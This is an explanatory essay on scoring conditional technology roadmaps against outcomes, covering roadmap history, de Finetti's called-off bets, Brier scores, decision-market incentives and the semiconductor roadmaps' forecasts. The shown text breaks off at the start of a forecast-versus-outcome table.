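# How well conditional technology roadmaps have predicted what happened

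## What a conditional technology roadmap states

A technology roadmap is a document in which experts set out dated technical steps towards a goal and what each step needs. Companies write roadmaps to match their research to the products they plan to sell. Industries write them so that suppliers and customers prepare for the same future, and governments use them to decide where to spend research money. The goals range from a better car radio to commercial fusion power. Most roadmaps are conditional, meaning that their dates hold only if certain things happen first, such as a parliament paying for a test reactor or somebody finding a material that survives inside it.

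The conditions make a roadmap hard to check afterwards. When a date passes with the goal still far off, the technical forecast may have been wrong, or the money may never have arrived. These two failures have quite different implications for how far to trust the next roadmap. The problem now matters for artificial intelligence too, where researchers and companies publish similar conditional forecasts with dates, some of which have already passed.

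### One sentence, four readings

In an invented example, a group of kidney specialists and engineers publishes a roadmap whose central claim is, "With $50 million a year and a filter membrane that resists clotting for twelve months, surgeons will implant the first artificial kidney in a patient by 2035." The money and the membrane are conditions, which must be met for the roadmap's dates to hold. The implant by 2035 is the outcome, the dated result the group predicts if the conditions are met. The group also writes that a prototype should keep a sheep alive for ninety days by 2031, which is a milestone, an intermediate dated step that anyone can check before the final goal is due. Finally, the group writes that half of all dialysis patients should have the device by 2045. This is a target, a result the group wants to reach, whether or not it expects to.

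Practitioners use "target" in a slightly different way. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines a target as a number that some technical variable must reach by a certain date. Its example is an energy-efficient car that does 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. "Must" here means that the product needs those numbers, and is not a prediction about whether engineers will reach them.

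Different readers might take the sentence about 2035 in different ways. A forecaster reads it as a conditional forecast and wants to know how probable an implant is by 2035 if the money and the membrane arrive. A journalist who shortens it to "artificial kidney by 2035" turns it into an unconditional forecast, which would also have to account for the chance that nobody funds the work. The group's own engineers read it as a plan that settles what they work on and in what order. The plan may be sensible to follow even if they privately give the date one chance in four. A hospital director may read the sentence as a target, which people often set to stretch themselves. A finance ministry official reads it as a request for money, with the date included to justify the sum.

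If both conditions are met but there is no implant by 2035, the forecaster has found an error, the official has reason to feel misled, and the hospital director has learned only that the target was hard to reach.

People have read the best-known real roadmap in most of these ways. Chip makers used it for more than two decades to agree on when each smaller generation of chip should arrive. Garcia and Bray give its figures for feature size (the width of the smallest structures on a chip) as an example of targets, but in the same sentence they write that the industry "projected" them. The figures fall from 0.5 microns in 1992 to 0.1 microns in 2007, in three-year steps. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, who sat on the roadmap's international committee, used the phrase "roadmap predictions" in the title of his talk in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.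 The committee itself was more guarded, and printed a notice on the front of the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) that the document was for "technology assessment only".

Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, a history of the method, describe the same document as a kind of challenge. Its authors assumed that Moore's law would continue (the number of components on a chip doubling about every two years) and asked what the industry would have to develop to make that happen. If this is right, they started with the dates and derived the research needs from them. Kerr and Phaal report that in 1997 a European association of research managers called this working "backwards", from a fixed target to the steps that would reach it. Working "forwards" means starting with what the technology can do and arriving at the target last. A date from a forwards roadmap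 is fairly good evidence of what its authors expected, but a date from a backwards roadmap is weaker evidence, since they might have written down the same year while doubting it.

Recent definitions still leave it unclear whether a roadmap is a forecast or a plan. *Roadmapping Roadmapping* (Phaal, Chaskel and colleagues, 2024) repeats a definition of a roadmap as "a structured visual chronology of strategic intent", which is closer to a plan than a forecast. *Agile Roadmapping* (O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston, 2021) holds that the process can be exploratory and normative at once, so one chart may mix what its makers think will happen with what they think should happen.

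### From car radios to national programmes

Histories of technology roadmapping usually begin at Motorola, the American electronics company. In the mid-1970s its managers wanted to match expensive research programmes to the products they hoped to sell, and in 1987 two employees, Charles Willyard and Cheryl McClees, described the resulting method in a journal. The company's first published roadmap was for car radios and covered the next ten years, according to the Institute for Manufacturing (2020) at Cambridge University. A full Motorola roadmap also covered the allocation of engineers and money, and ended with a "minority report" for promising ideas that lacked both consensus and a persuasive advocate.

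Kerr and Phaal found much earlier examples in archives. In 1963 engineers in the American space programme drew "a coarse roadmap of space missions". The chart had no dates, but its presenters gave some in the accompanying talk, including "probably post-1980" for crewed flights to Mars or Venus. By the 1970s aerospace contractors, the US Air Force and energy laboratories were drawing similar charts. One of these laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, said in a 1977 fusion report that its plan was "not a roadmap of the most direct route" to the programme's goals. It wanted a tool for adjusting the pace to technical progress, national needs and the country's commitment to fusion. The same report has a chart for 1980 to 2008 that overlays a cautious, an aggressive and an accelerated plan. Kerr and Phaal consider it a good example of a roadmap, despite that disclaimer. It also illustrates conditional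 dates clearly, because it shows three schedules for a single goal.

Industry-wide roadmaps came later. SEMATECH, the chip makers' research consortium, drew up the first ones for semiconductors in 1987, according to *International Technology Roadmaps*, an account of the American semiconductor experience. A broader effort followed in 1991, when ninety participants at a government-sponsored workshop were asked for roadmaps that, "if followed", would help to carry the American industry to world leadership by 2000. The industry's trade association took over the next year. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the first international edition appeared in 1999. The last came out in 2015.

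By then governments were sponsoring or issuing many roadmaps. Canada's industry department co-sponsored 40 between 1995 and 2011, involving more than 2,700 companies, and Japan's economy ministry has regularly issued a set since 2005. These roadmaps look further ahead than most company plans. Garcia and Bray write that an industry roadmap usually looks 10 to 15 years ahead or more, with intermediate points every three to five years.

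### Authors who need the money

The managers who commission a company roadmap are often the ones who will use it, as O'Sullivan and colleagues point out. If its dates are unrealistic, those managers suffer the consequences. The users of a government roadmap are usually more scattered, across agencies and research organisations, and the experts who supply its content bring their own interests and priorities. Many of these experts work in the field that might receive funding because of the roadmap.

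Advocates of roadmapping have said openly that it helps win funding. In *Science Roadmaps*, Galvin (1998), who had run Motorola when it developed its roadmaps, urged scientists to adopt the method. He listed among its merits that roadmaps "attract resources from business and government". In engineering, he thought, they had made officials less inclined to question spending on fundamental technology. Kerr and Phaal quote a similar remark from two writers on the oil company BP, who found that the charts helped persuade general managers with little sympathy for technical arguments to accept that research money was well spent.

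Ronald Kostoff of the US Office of Naval Research argued in *Science and Technology Text Mining* (2003) that if a roadmap's purpose is to attract investors, its quality is measured by the money that follows, and how well it represents the technology is "of little consequence". He also noted that no independent tests of roadmap quality existed.

The incentive is strongest when funding is one of the conditions. Authors then have a reason to choose a date near enough to interest the funder. They also run little risk, because if the funder pays less than they asked, nobody can show that the date was wrong. But authors who expect their funder to hold them to their dates have good reason to be cautious. Kostoff imagined a roadmap for high-energy batteries whose goals are all met exactly on schedule fifteen years later. This might reflect excellent foresight, or the authors might have set easy goals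 when the field could have gone much further.

Authors with a stake in a technology may still be right about it, and they are often the people who know it best. It would be hard to write a useful fusion roadmap, for example, without consulting fusion researchers. Partial remedies for bias include Motorola's minority report and Galvin's advice to involve as many working professionals as possible and give dissenting views equal treatment. But readers cannot tell from a roadmap alone which way its authors' incentives pushed them, or how strongly.

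### Four kinds of condition

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, includes conditions in its definition of a roadmap. Its *Introduction to Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2012) defines a roadmap as a set of "technical, policy, legal, financial, market & organizational requirements". This report sorts conditions into four broader kinds, which is enough for comparing roadmaps with what happened later.

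| Kind of condition | Example from the kidney roadmap | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | $50 million a year, and enough engineers to spend it well | Whoever holds the budget |
| Technical breakthrough | A membrane that resists clotting for twelve months | Nobody; money and effort only buy attempts |
| Outside circumstances | Regulators allow a trial in patients | Regulators, courts, customers, events |
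| Silent condition | The only supplier of the membrane's raw material stays in business | Anyone or no one, since the authors never wrote it down |

Whether a roadmap's authors control a condition depends as much on who they are as on the kind of condition. If a Motorola roadmap assumed steady funding, Motorola's own managers could decide whether to provide it. A national laboratory's funding depends on legislators, who may decide it every year and for reasons unrelated to the technology. The companies that write an industry roadmap have partial control, because they spend much of the money it calls for but cannot commit one another. Authors who miss a date because they didn't do something within their power are more to blame than authors whose funder withdrew.

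Technical conditions can also come very close to restating the outcome. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) stated that performance would keep to its past trends only if engineers found new ways of designing circuits and whole systems. This is no doubt true, but the condition cannot be checked separately from the result, because one would judge whether there was enough innovation by whether the trends continued. The kidney group did better by naming a membrane and a period of twelve months, since a laboratory could test such a membrane years before any surgeon implanted a kidney.

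Outside circumstances can be just as vague. In the IEA's 2012 presentation, annual carbon dioxide emissions from energy reach 58 billion tonnes if there are no new energy and climate policies. With a carbon price and "strong policies", they fall to 16 billion tonnes, half the earlier level, by 2050. Giving both figures is good practice because it shows the reader how much the result depends on the condition. However, two people could still disagree in 2050 about whether the policies had been strong.

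Unstated conditions are probably the most common kind, though nobody can count them. Garcia and Bray advise authors to list the "show-stoppers" that would make the roadmap fail, and to name the areas it leaves out. Few seem to do so. O'Sullivan and colleagues observe that roadmaps for science and innovation policy rarely contain any statement of their limitations. Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications firm, went much further and drew separate risk roadmaps, on which its planners placed each important assumption, such as the growth of a market, at the date they expected to learn whether it was true. Kerr and Phaal describe the practice as still rare. Without such a record, defenders of a failed roadmap can nearly always find an unwritten assumption that did not hold, and critics can reply that competent authors would have foreseen the problem.

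### Five cases

Semiconductors, the human genome, fusion power, whole brain emulation and self-driving cars make a useful comparison because their conditions were met to such different degrees. Chip makers revised their roadmap every few years and paid for much of the work themselves, so they had unusual control over their own conditions. The planners of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, asked for a steady budget over many years and broadly received it. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, the US federal energy research agency of the time, combined technical, schedule and budget projections, but actual budgets soon fell below those its faster schedules required. Whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain into software, has a detailed roadmap, but no government or company has adopted it as a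 programme. Self-driving cars had plentiful funding, but the dates came mostly from company announcements that left many of the conditions unstated.

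## How to score a forecast whose conditions may not be met

Suppose an energy laboratory publishes a roadmap for a new kind of power plant. The roadmap gives a 70% chance of a working plant by 2040 if the government funds the programme and a 10% chance if it does not. It puts the chance of funding at 30%. The government does not fund the programme, and there is no working plant by 2040. Depending on the scoring rule, the forecast scores very well, scores badly, or cannot be checked.

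Real roadmaps rarely contain such tidy numbers, but the example helps show what each rule rewards. Some of the obvious rules reward rather odd things.

### Counting every miss, or hardly any

The simplest rule is to count every miss. If a roadmap gave a date for a plant and there was no plant by then, the forecast was wrong. This rule has the advantage that nobody can argue their way out of it. It is also fair to forecasters who could have met the condition themselves, such as a company that sets its own research budget. In the laboratory's case, however, it counts the finance ministry's decision against the engineers, and would do so even if every technical claim in the roadmap were correct.

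Central bank staff often forecast inflation and growth on the assumption that interest rates will follow a set path, commonly no change, even when they expect something different. They may not want to predict what their own policymakers will decide. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, report that economists most commonly ignored the assumption and tested the forecasts as if they were unconditional. This may do little harm over one quarter, when interest rates have had no time to move far or to affect much. It is harder to defend at longer horizons, and roadmaps often look ten years ahead or more.

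A much more lenient rule comes from elementary logic. Logicians usually treat "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so it counts as true whenever A is false. Under this rule, "if the government funds us, there will be a plant by 2040" became true when the government refused, and it would have done so whatever date the forecast gave. An author could get a perfect record by attaching a condition that can never hold to every forecast, such as a budget larger than the world economy.

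The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti noticed the difficulty in a 1928 manuscript, which Baratgin (2021) brought to light in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*. De Finetti imagined someone who bets that a coin will land heads if he throws it, and then does not throw it. His statement is true under the logician's rule, but he can hardly claim to have won the bet.

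### Calling the bet off

De Finetti allowed a third result. A conditional claim is true if the condition and the outcome both happen, false if the condition happens without the outcome, and neither if the condition is not met. In lectures at Trieste in 1932, he compared it to a bet on a football match that is void if the teams draw. The table shows the three rules for the claim that the plant will work if the government funds it.

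| Funded? | Plant by 2040? | Counting every miss | Logician's rule | De Finetti's bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | True | Won |
| Yes | No | Wrong | False | Lost |
| No | Yes | Right | True | Called off |
| No | No | Wrong | True | Called off |

The refund also gives an exact meaning to the 70%. Suppose a ticket costs *q* dollars. If the government funds the programme, the ticket pays $1 if the plant works and nothing if there is no plant. If there is no funding, the buyer gets the *q* dollars back. By the authors' estimates, the chance of both funding and a working plant is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the chance of a refund is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The fair price therefore satisfies *q* = 0.21 + 0.7*q*, so *q* is 0.70. In general, the fair price is the probability that both things happen divided by the probability of the condition, which is the usual definition of conditional probability.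 De Finetti derived it from the requirement that nobody should accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The fair price does not depend on the chance of funding, so two people who disagree about that chance can still agree on the 70%.

Calling off a forecast when its conditions are not met leaves the claim untested, though it seems fair to give the authors neither credit nor blame. Authors whose conditions rarely hold could publish for decades without being marked wrong. Conditions that nearly restate the outcome, like the call for new design methods in the 2001 semiconductor roadmap, are worse, because the forecast counts as correct if progress continues and is called off if progress stops.

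Calling bets off can also reward dishonesty when the forecasts influence the decision. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues studied markets in which experts bet on the result of each option before somebody chooses one. In their example, a manager will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, so she can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. Her best move is to pretend B is incompetent by pushing B's figure below 70%. The manager then hires A and the bets on B are called off, so she loses no money on her false claim.

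The power plant's forecasters are in a similar position. If they win the funding, nobody will test their figure of 10% for a world without it, so they can understate what would happen without the money. Chen and colleagues proved that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their method divides each score by that chance, so an option with one chance in twenty counts twenty times as much when it is chosen. A ministry using this method would have to decide some large projects by lottery, and I know of no ministry that would agree to that.

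Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid the lottery by scoring experts on a proxy that is related to the merit of the options and can be checked whichever one is chosen. For a roadmap, the nearest equivalent is probably an early milestone that the existing budget covers. If the roadmap's forecast for next year's laboratory test is badly wrong, that is some reason to doubt its 70% forecast, even if the plant is never funded.

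### Judging what would have happened

Most people would rather know whether the plant would have worked if the government had funded it. The question is reasonable, and there is sometimes evidence about it, for example if another country funded a similar design or the main components later passed their tests. But nobody can observe what would have happened by 2040 with a different budget.

There is also little reason to trust people's judgement here, especially about their own forecasts. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts readily accepted that history had nearly gone another way when this protected their conditional forecasts from refutation. They reasoned that they had been almost right because the predicted outcome had almost occurred. This tendency was strongest among experts who scored high on a need for closure and simplicity.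 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, later ran a programme on questions about how history would have differed if somebody had acted otherwise. It reported that no earlier research had systematically studied how to improve such reasoning.

Counterfactual judgements can help explain a result if the people making them give their evidence. But they make poor scores, because two informed people can reach opposite conclusions and neither has to concede.

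### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The remaining option is to score the condition and the conditional claim separately. This requires a way to score probabilities. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

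Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that forecasters would game the scoring system instead of saying what they really thought. His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and, for a yes-or-no event, is exactly twice the modern figure. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who knew only the overall frequency and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

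A little algebra shows why exaggeration does not pay. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster believes and *q* the probability that she states. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and she can't change it. The second term is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one she believes, and it is zero only if *q* equals *p*. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100% to impress a funder.

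*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Some natural-looking rules fail this test, such as scoring by the absolute difference between the probability and the result, without squaring it. Lower scores are better under this rule, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% does better by saying 100%, with an expected score of 0.30, than by saying 70%, with an expected score of 0.42.

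A forecaster who is right to say 70% will still get a bad score of 0.49 three times in ten, so one bad score is weak evidence against anyone. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only for the same set of events, since some things are harder to predict than others. A chip maker with a better average score than a fusion laboratory may have had easier events to predict.

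Meteorologists deal with this partly by comparing each forecaster with a simple reference forecast. Brier's forecaster had about 55% less error than a constant forecast of 30% would have had (1 − 0.19/0.42). The right reference for a roadmap is much less clear, because there is no long record of plants like this one.

### One plant, several scores

The three forecasts in the power plant roadmap imply a fourth, which is that the overall chance of a plant, funded or not, is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. The table also includes the forecast of a reader who saw "70%" in a headline and took it as the chance of a plant whatever the government did. The first row gives the scores for what happened, and the other rows give those for what might have happened.

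| What happened | Forecast for the branch that occurred | All-in forecast (28%) | Funding forecast (30%) | Reader who took 70% as unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No funding, no plant | 0.01 | 0.078 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| No funding, plant | 0.81 | 0.518 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Funding, plant | 0.09 | 0.518 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Funding, no plant | 0.49 | 0.078 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The 0.01 measures how well the authors predicted a world without funding. They said a plant was unlikely in that world, and none appeared. This is a good score for a fairly easy forecast, but it gives no information about the 70% forecast, which is called off. If they had claimed 99% with funding, they would still have scored 0.01.

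The funding score of 0.09 measures the forecasters' political judgement. They thought the government would probably refuse the funding, and it did. Many roadmaps don't forecast whether their conditions will be met, so readers have to guess how likely the authors thought those conditions were.

The all-in score of 0.078 measures how useful the forecast was to someone who only wanted to know whether to expect a plant, such as the owner of a rival power station. It mixes engineering with politics. The score is also 0.078 in the last row, where the government paid and the plant failed anyway. The difference between these two cases doesn't matter to the rival, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the next technical claim from the same source, and the all-in score doesn't show it.

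Finally, the 0.49 comes from misreading a conditional 70% as an unconditional one. It would be unfair to count that score against a roadmap that stated its condition clearly, but a roadmap that put the date on the cover and the condition in an appendix is partly to blame for the misreading.

### Conditions met in part

Funders seldom provide exactly what a roadmap asks for, or nothing at all. If a programme receives 60% of the money, discarding the forecast wastes useful evidence, while scoring it in full ignores the missing 40%. It is better to compare what happened with what the roadmap's own reasoning implies for the money that did arrive. This splits the forecast's error into two parts. Input error comes from conditions turning out differently than assumed. Response error is what remains after the real conditions replace the assumed ones.

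The best example I know of comes from climate science. A climate model calculates warming from assumed future emissions, but emissions depend on economies and governments, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) scored 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001, each in two ways.

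First they compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. They called a projection consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. On this test, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent.

The second test allowed for wrong inputs. Climate scientists measure the combined influence of greenhouse gases and other factors on the planet's energy balance as "forcing", in watts per square metre. In eight of the projections, forcing had grown significantly faster or slower than it did in reality. Hausfather and colleagues therefore calculated how much warming went with each unit of human-caused forcing, both in the projection and in the real record. They multiplied the ratio by 3.7, the forcing that results from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, to get a figure in degrees:

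implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

A model that assumed too much methane, and so projected too much warming, can still pass this test if its ratio was right. Of the 17, 14 were consistent.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress. Its middle scenario, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual growth. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so a rough estimate of the response error is about a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues found that the scenario was consistent with observations once they accounted for the difference in forcing.

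Five projections that had failed the first test passed the second, which allowed for their inputs, but one from 1970 passed only the first. It had projected about the right warming with too strong a response to forcing. Several other early models also had responses at the high end and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so the two errors partly cancelled. Although more projections passed the second test, the average skill score (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change) was 0.69 on both.

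The method assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing. This works when the assumed and real inputs differ moderately, but not when they differ greatly. Hansen's lowest scenario held forcing nearly constant after 2000, which is very far from what happened. It failed the second test, even though the two scenarios that passed came from the same model.

The difficulty is greater for roadmaps because nobody has a well-tested law relating money to progress. Suppose a programme plans to finish in 10 years on $100 million a year, but gets $50 million a year and finishes in 25. If progress depends on total spending, the job needs $1 billion, which takes 20 years at the lower rate. Of the 15-year delay, 10 years are then input error, caused by the smaller budget, and 5 are response error, because the planners were too optimistic about the technology. If instead $30 million a year goes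 on keeping the laboratory open, the plan had $70 million a year for research, or $700 million in total, and the actual budget left only $20 million a year. The job should then have taken 35 years, 10 more than it did.

The same history can thus make the forecasters look careless or brilliant. The least arbitrary solution is to use a relationship stated in the roadmap itself, which is possible when it gives different schedules for different budgets, as some fusion plans did. Without one, reporting a range is more honest.

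Faust and Wright had a better chance of estimating the relationship, because central banks publish forecasts every few months. They began with the gap between the interest rates a bank assumed and the rates it probably expected, which they could estimate from prices in financial markets. They then estimated how strongly this gap affected the forecasts for inflation and growth, and tested whether the bank could have predicted the remaining errors from what it knew at the time. The tests gave some evidence that the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had both used their information imperfectly. Some of this evidence was stronger than in a test that ignored the conditions, so ignoring a condition can make a forecaster look better than it should, as well as worse.

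Faust and Wright (2008) call the conditions a "substantial impediment" to judging the quality of conditional forecasts, and warn that flaws may go unnoticed for longer than they would in unconditional ones. *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, adds that there has been little work on how to evaluate conditional forecasts, even though they are common. Evaluation is difficult even with decades of quarterly data, so it will not be easy with a single roadmap.

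### Conditions added later

Defenders of a failed roadmap often bring up unwritten conditions after the date has passed. A reasonable rule is that only conditions in the published document can void a forecast, except when a neutral reader, asked on the day of publication, would have agreed that an event should void it. The exception is needed because no roadmap can list every war and earthquake. The destruction of the laboratory would qualify, but an ordinary delay in getting a permit would not.

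When a roadmap's condition is vague, such as "adequate funding" with no sum named, the best substitute for the missing figure is the amount its authors requested in budget documents from the same period. If they requested no specific amount, it seems right to count the vagueness against the roadmap, since its authors could have prevented it. Otherwise the least precise roadmaps would get the most generous scores.

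Technical breakthroughs raise another problem. If the kidney group gets its $50 million a year but nobody finds the membrane, the conditional forecast is called off because one of its two conditions failed. But the group's members were best placed to judge whether such a membrane was likely, and calling off the forecast leaves that judgment unscored. It would be better to also score their forecast of the breakthrough, if they gave one, and to note the omission if they did not.

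### When funders pick the winners

A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still mislead a funder. Suppose 50 proposed projects are promising, each with a 60% chance of success, and 50 are weak, each with a 10% chance, whether or not they are funded. The funder can tell them apart and backs only the promising ones. A forecast of "60% if funded, 10% if not" is then accurate and will score well, but the funder would be wrong to conclude from it that funding raises the chance of success by 50 points.

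Statisticians call this confounding: the quality of the project affects both whether it gets money and whether it succeeds. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, describes a similar case. A website owner has banned some commenters and will reinstate those whose written appeals persuade him. An assistant screens the appeals and passes on only those with at least an 80% chance of success. People who bet on "reinstated, if the appeal is read" should then give every appeal at least 80%, however bad it is, because a bad one will not be read and the bet will be called off. (A reader replied that better-informed bettors could upset this result, which seems correct, but the basic problem remains.)

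Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using betting markets. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes the distinction as one between observing and doing. Seeing that a project has been funded tells you something about how good it was, but funding it yourself doesn't. The bias can also make funding look harmful, for instance when a government gives extra money to programmes that are already in trouble.

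Hanson acknowledges this problem in *Conditional Markets*, where he lists it as "decision selection bias". According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a critical essay, he replies that it is rare if the market determines the decision or if the decision-makers are allowed to trade. That may be a good answer for markets designed that way, but it is little help with roadmaps, where officials know things about the projects that outsiders do not and have no market in which to reveal them.

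The reliable remedy is to make the decision at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. On 20, the decision is made by coin toss and the bets count. A research agency could perhaps do this with small grants. No such experiment exists for fusion reactors or genome projects, and people may also coordinate their work around a published roadmap and so help it come true. A good record for funded roadmaps is therefore evidence that their authors could predict what funded programmes achieve, but much weaker evidence about what the funding caused.

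### Usefulness instead of accuracy

Some people would object to scoring forecasts for accuracy. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that accuracy is desirable but not necessary for a successful technology forecast. In its view, a forecast succeeds if people can act on it and their decisions turn out better than they would have without it. Long before that, Brier mentioned a similar complaint about weather forecasts, that those with the best scores may not be the most useful.

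A roadmap can be useful even if its dates are wrong. Two laboratories may learn from it that they are duplicating each other's work, or readers may notice that nobody is developing a part that everyone will need. A forecast of a shortage can even turn out to be false because people acted on it in time to prevent the shortage.

However, usefulness is harder to measure than accuracy. To show that a roadmap improved decisions, one has to estimate what people would have decided without it, which is another judgement about what might have happened. The National Research Council accepts that nobody can tell whether a decision was good without hindsight. And for many decisions, a forecast is useful mainly because it is accurate. If a government closes its old power stations because a roadmap forecast new ones by 2040, and that date is wrong, the roadmap has not helped the government, however well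 organised it is.

I think the objection succeeds for roadmaps used purely as plans. It does not apply to a date offered as a reason to spend money. It is fair to conclude that a roadmap organised research well but predicted it badly, as long as the first finding does not replace the second.

### Four questions for each case

Most roadmaps give dates without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score without inventing them. A scorer can still separate the condition from the conditional claim by asking four questions.

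1. What was the condition? The answer should come from the roadmap as published, with the sum of money or the technical threshold if it gives one.
2. Did the condition hold? If it held in part, the size of the shortfall matters, and so does its timing, since money that arrives five years late cannot pay for work that was due in the first year.
3. Did the outcome arrive on time? This needs an answer even if the condition failed, because an outcome that arrives anyway suggests that the condition was less necessary than the authors thought.
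4. Was the stated link between them right? If the condition held and the outcome came late or not at all, that counts against the link, and strongly so if the authors were confident. If the condition held in part, the answer depends on how much of the miss was response error. If it failed and the outcome did not arrive, the forecast is called off.

The forecast for the invented power plant was conditional on government funding. The government did not fund the plant, and it had not been built by 2040, so it remains unknown whether 70% was a reasonable figure.

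## Repeated editions compared with outcomes: the semiconductor roadmaps

The chip makers' roadmap had three American editions, in 1992, 1994 and 1997, before the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) replaced them. The ITRS usually had a full edition in odd years and an update in even ones. Its last edition, dated 2015, came out in 2016. Most editions covered about the next 15 years, so readers can compare several forecasts for the same year and see how the experts changed their minds as it approached.

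The semiconductor roadmaps' forecasts of how small chip features would become were good, though too cautious for the first decade, but their forecasts of chip speed were far too high. The 2001 edition projected that processors would reach almost 29 gigahertz by 2016, and the fastest ones on sale that year ran at about 5 gigahertz.

### How the experts arrived at their dates

The 1992 edition came out of a three-day workshop in Irving, Texas, chaired by Gordon Moore of Intel and attended by about 200 people from companies, universities and government. They split into eleven working groups on subjects such as packaging and lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light). According to *International Technology Roadmaps*, the groups started from a draft table in which feature sizes followed historical trends, then worked out what each part of the industry would have to deliver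 to keep up with it. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer (the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once), allotting 35% to lithography.

In 1994 the organisers assumed that the complexity of chips would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this but could not agree on how much progress would slow, or when, so the committee kept the old rate.

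By 2001 the roadmap involved 839 experts, more than half of them from chip makers, but the central committee still set the headline figures first and passed them down to the working groups. In the 2001 ITRS, the committee called this a "top-down business incentive", meant to balance the groups' tendency to become conservative. The headline figures are therefore weaker evidence of what the experts believed than they seem, because the committee deliberately made them ambitious.

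### What the dates depended on

The committee marked the technical conditions in colour, which makes them unusually easy to find. In the 2001 tables, a white cell means that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, a yellow cell that they knew of one, and a red cell that they knew of none. The committee complained that some readers treated every number as certain, whatever its colour, and called this "a serious mistake".

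Red had two meanings, however. The experts thought the industry would eventually reach some red values, perhaps late, although they had little confidence in any method proposed so far. They thought it would never reach others, either because progress would end or because engineers would find a way round the problem. The tables use the same red for both, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts thought the industry would reach a particular value. The 2005 ITRS states that red numbers were only warnings and should not be interpreted as targets.

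The economic conditions were much vaguer. Since 1992, the premise had been that smaller features would cut the cost of each transistor or bit of memory by about 25% a year, and that the chip market would therefore grow by about 17% a year. That growth mattered because sales pay for research and new factories. No edition specified how much the industry had to spend to stay on schedule.

### Half-pitch, gate length and node names

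The wires on a chip run in parallel lines. The pitch is the distance from one edge of a line to the same edge of the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. If the lines and the gaps between them are equally wide, the half-pitch is the width of one line. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off. Its length is roughly the distance the current crosses, so a shorter gate usually makes a faster switch. The clock frequency is the number of steps a processor takes per second, measured in gigahertz (billions per second).

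These sizes can differ a lot within a single generation of chips. For 2001, the ITRS gave a half-pitch of 130 nanometres for memory chips and 150 for processors, but a finished gate length of 65 nanometres for processors. (There are 1,000 nanometres in a micron.) It called the generation the 130-nanometre "node", after the half-pitch of the memory chips. In 2005 the committee dropped the node as its main measure, because memory chips no longer determined how fast other chips shrank.

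Manufacturers kept using node names, which gradually stopped corresponding to any measurement. Intel called its leading process in 2016 "14 nanometres", but the half-pitch of its most closely spaced wires was about 26 nanometres. The 2001 edition had forecast a processor half-pitch of 22 nanometres for that year, so Intel narrowly missed the forecast, though it would seem to have beaten it easily if the node name were taken as the half-pitch.

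The roadmap counted a generation as in production only when one company was shipping 10,000 chips a month and a second had started production within three months. Its dates are therefore for the leading companies, and many factories were years behind them.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives the clock frequency of the fastest commercial processors, which IBM made. This choice favors the roadmap, since ordinary desktop processors ran at about 3 gigahertz in 2007 and 4 in 2016.

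| Edition | Forecast | Outcome |
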